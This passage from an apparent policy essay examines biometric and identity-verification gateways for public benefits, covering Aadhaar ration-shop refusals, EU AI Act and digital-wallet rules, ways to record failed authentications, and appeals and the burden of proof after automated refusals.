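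The number of checks keeps growing. From 1 October 2026 India required biometric authentication for refills of subsidised cooking gas, as Burt (2026) reported in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*. Muralidharan and colleagues had already counted 183 central government schemes and 301 state-level uses of Aadhaar. Some of these services don't need a fallback because they don't need the check. For example, a clinic that teaches farmers about crops doesn't need to verify identity, because a stranger who attends doesn't take anyone else's place.

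### What happens at the counter

Official exception rules do not help everyone they cover. The Center for Global Development found that staff followed them unevenly. Some ignored the alternatives and told people to come back another day, and the risk of being turned away was greatest for the people least able to argue. The Hans India reported in 2017 that most ration dealers refused customers instead of using the exception procedure.

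Dealers have a reason to turn away customers who can't be authenticated instead of granting exceptions. A refusal takes a minute, while an exception means paperwork and perhaps questions from an auditor. The register makes the problem worse because it lists only the people who received a benefit without authentication, so a dealer who turns twenty people away has no entries to explain. An auditor could correct for this by looking for shops with suspiciously few exceptions.

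### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Providers must design these systems so that a person can disregard or reverse the output. Authorities must keep the systems' logs for at least six months and tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

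These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, people can rely on EU data protection law, which already lets them contest a significant decision made solely by a machine and ask for a human to review it.

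The AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not cover many of the systems that can fail at a gateway. It exempts biometric systems that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be, so an ordinary face matcher at sign-in is not high-risk under the biometric heading. A formula that officials wrote by hand, like the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, probably doesn't count as AI under the Act.

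A separate EU regulation from 2024 covers digital wallets, phone apps that hold a person's official identity and other documents. Each member state must offer one by late December 2026, and public services that require electronic identification must accept it. Banks, telecoms companies and several other industries have about a year longer to do so. People can choose whether to use a wallet. Member states may not restrict or disadvantage those who don't, and existing ways to prove identity must stay available.

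That is a stronger guarantee of a fallback than anything in India's template for adults. It matters for wallet users too, because a state must suspend its wallet after a serious security breach. But a right to another route does not make the route independent. If a country issues both the wallet and the plastic card from one population register, someone wrongly listed as dead will have trouble with both.

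### Counting the people an operator refuses

In 2018 India's IT minister told parliament that authentication failure could not cause anyone to lose a benefit. In the same answer he said that UIDAI, the identity authority, kept no record of failures by state, month or scheme because the law did not require one. UIDAI therefore could not have checked whether his first statement was true.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe a man who goes home after his fingerprint fails at his usual ration shop, while the national figures look excellent. They want operators to record each failed transaction in enough detail to show officials where it happened and who has to act. Officials could then find a broken scanner quickly, but these records are not enough, because a count of transactions can't show how many people went without rations.

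Suppose two food shops each have 500 customers a month. In the first, 490 people succeed at once, and the other ten fail three times each and leave without food. In the second, 30 people fail once and then succeed, and everyone else succeeds at once. The failure rates are almost the same, with 30 failures in 520 attempts (5.8%) at the first shop and 30 in 530 (5.7%) at the second. The operator can tell the two shops apart only if it links each person's attempts.

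Linked records also help to find the cause of failures. If one woman fails the fingerprint check at every shop, the problem is probably her fingers or her record. If everyone fails at one shop, it is the scanner, the signal or the dealer. Failure rates by age, sex and district show whether a change to the threshold has harmed one group more. Few gateways record a person's occupation or disability, so an operator would need a survey to find out how often bricklayers or blind people fail.

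Average resolution times can mislead if they leave out open cases. Suppose an operator refuses 100 genuine people, resolves 90 of their cases in two days each, and leaves ten open for six months. Averaging only the closed cases gives two days. Reporting the share of cases still open after a week and after a month would also count the other ten people.

Some people never appear in any log, such as households in Jharkhand that never reached the scanner because their ration cards weren't linked to Aadhaar. Andhra Pradesh automatically calls beneficiaries after each service they use and passes complaints to staff, who must resolve them within a set time. For food rations alone, this could mean around 10 million calls a month. But if a completed service triggers the call, someone who left with nothing may not get one. An operator could look for such people by checking who collected food every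 month for a year and then stopped.

All this requires the operator to keep a history of where each person went and when, which is itself a privacy risk. Chakraborty and colleagues note that Estonia lets citizens see who has accessed their data, and any gateway that records refusals should probably do the same. It could also delete the link between a record and a named person once the case is closed.

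### Appeals and the burden of proof

People refused by a gateway often have no decision to appeal, because they see only a message to try again later and no official has formally turned them down. A useful appeal therefore starts with a written refusal that identifies the failed step, since someone with a blurred passport photograph needs a different remedy from someone with no linked file.

It is fair to ask a new applicant to show who she is. After a refusal, though, the operator holds nearly all the relevant evidence, including the video, the score, the threshold and the error rates. Ruth can produce her passport, a tenancy agreement and a neighbour who has known her for twenty years, but without access to the matcher she can't show that it made a mistake. It therefore makes sense for her to offer ordinary evidence and for the operator to explain why it is not enough.

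The case is stronger when a department wants to stop a payment it has already approved. Robodebt made people find old payslips to disprove a debt, and Michigan's system treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Under both systems, people lost money because they could not disprove the state's claim in time, even though the state had not proved it.

Departments have a reason to resist having to prove fraud before they stop paying, because some impostors would collect for months, and investigators can't always show that a person is not who he claims to be. A short freeze on new bank details, while payments to the old account continue, addresses much of this concern, but it won't help if the old account belongs to the thief.

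An appeal is also a second route, so the common-cause formula applies to it. If the reviewer sees only that Ruth scored 74 against a threshold of 80, they will refuse her again, so β is 1. They may let her in if they can look at her nine-year-old passport photograph and have the power to accept a newer one.
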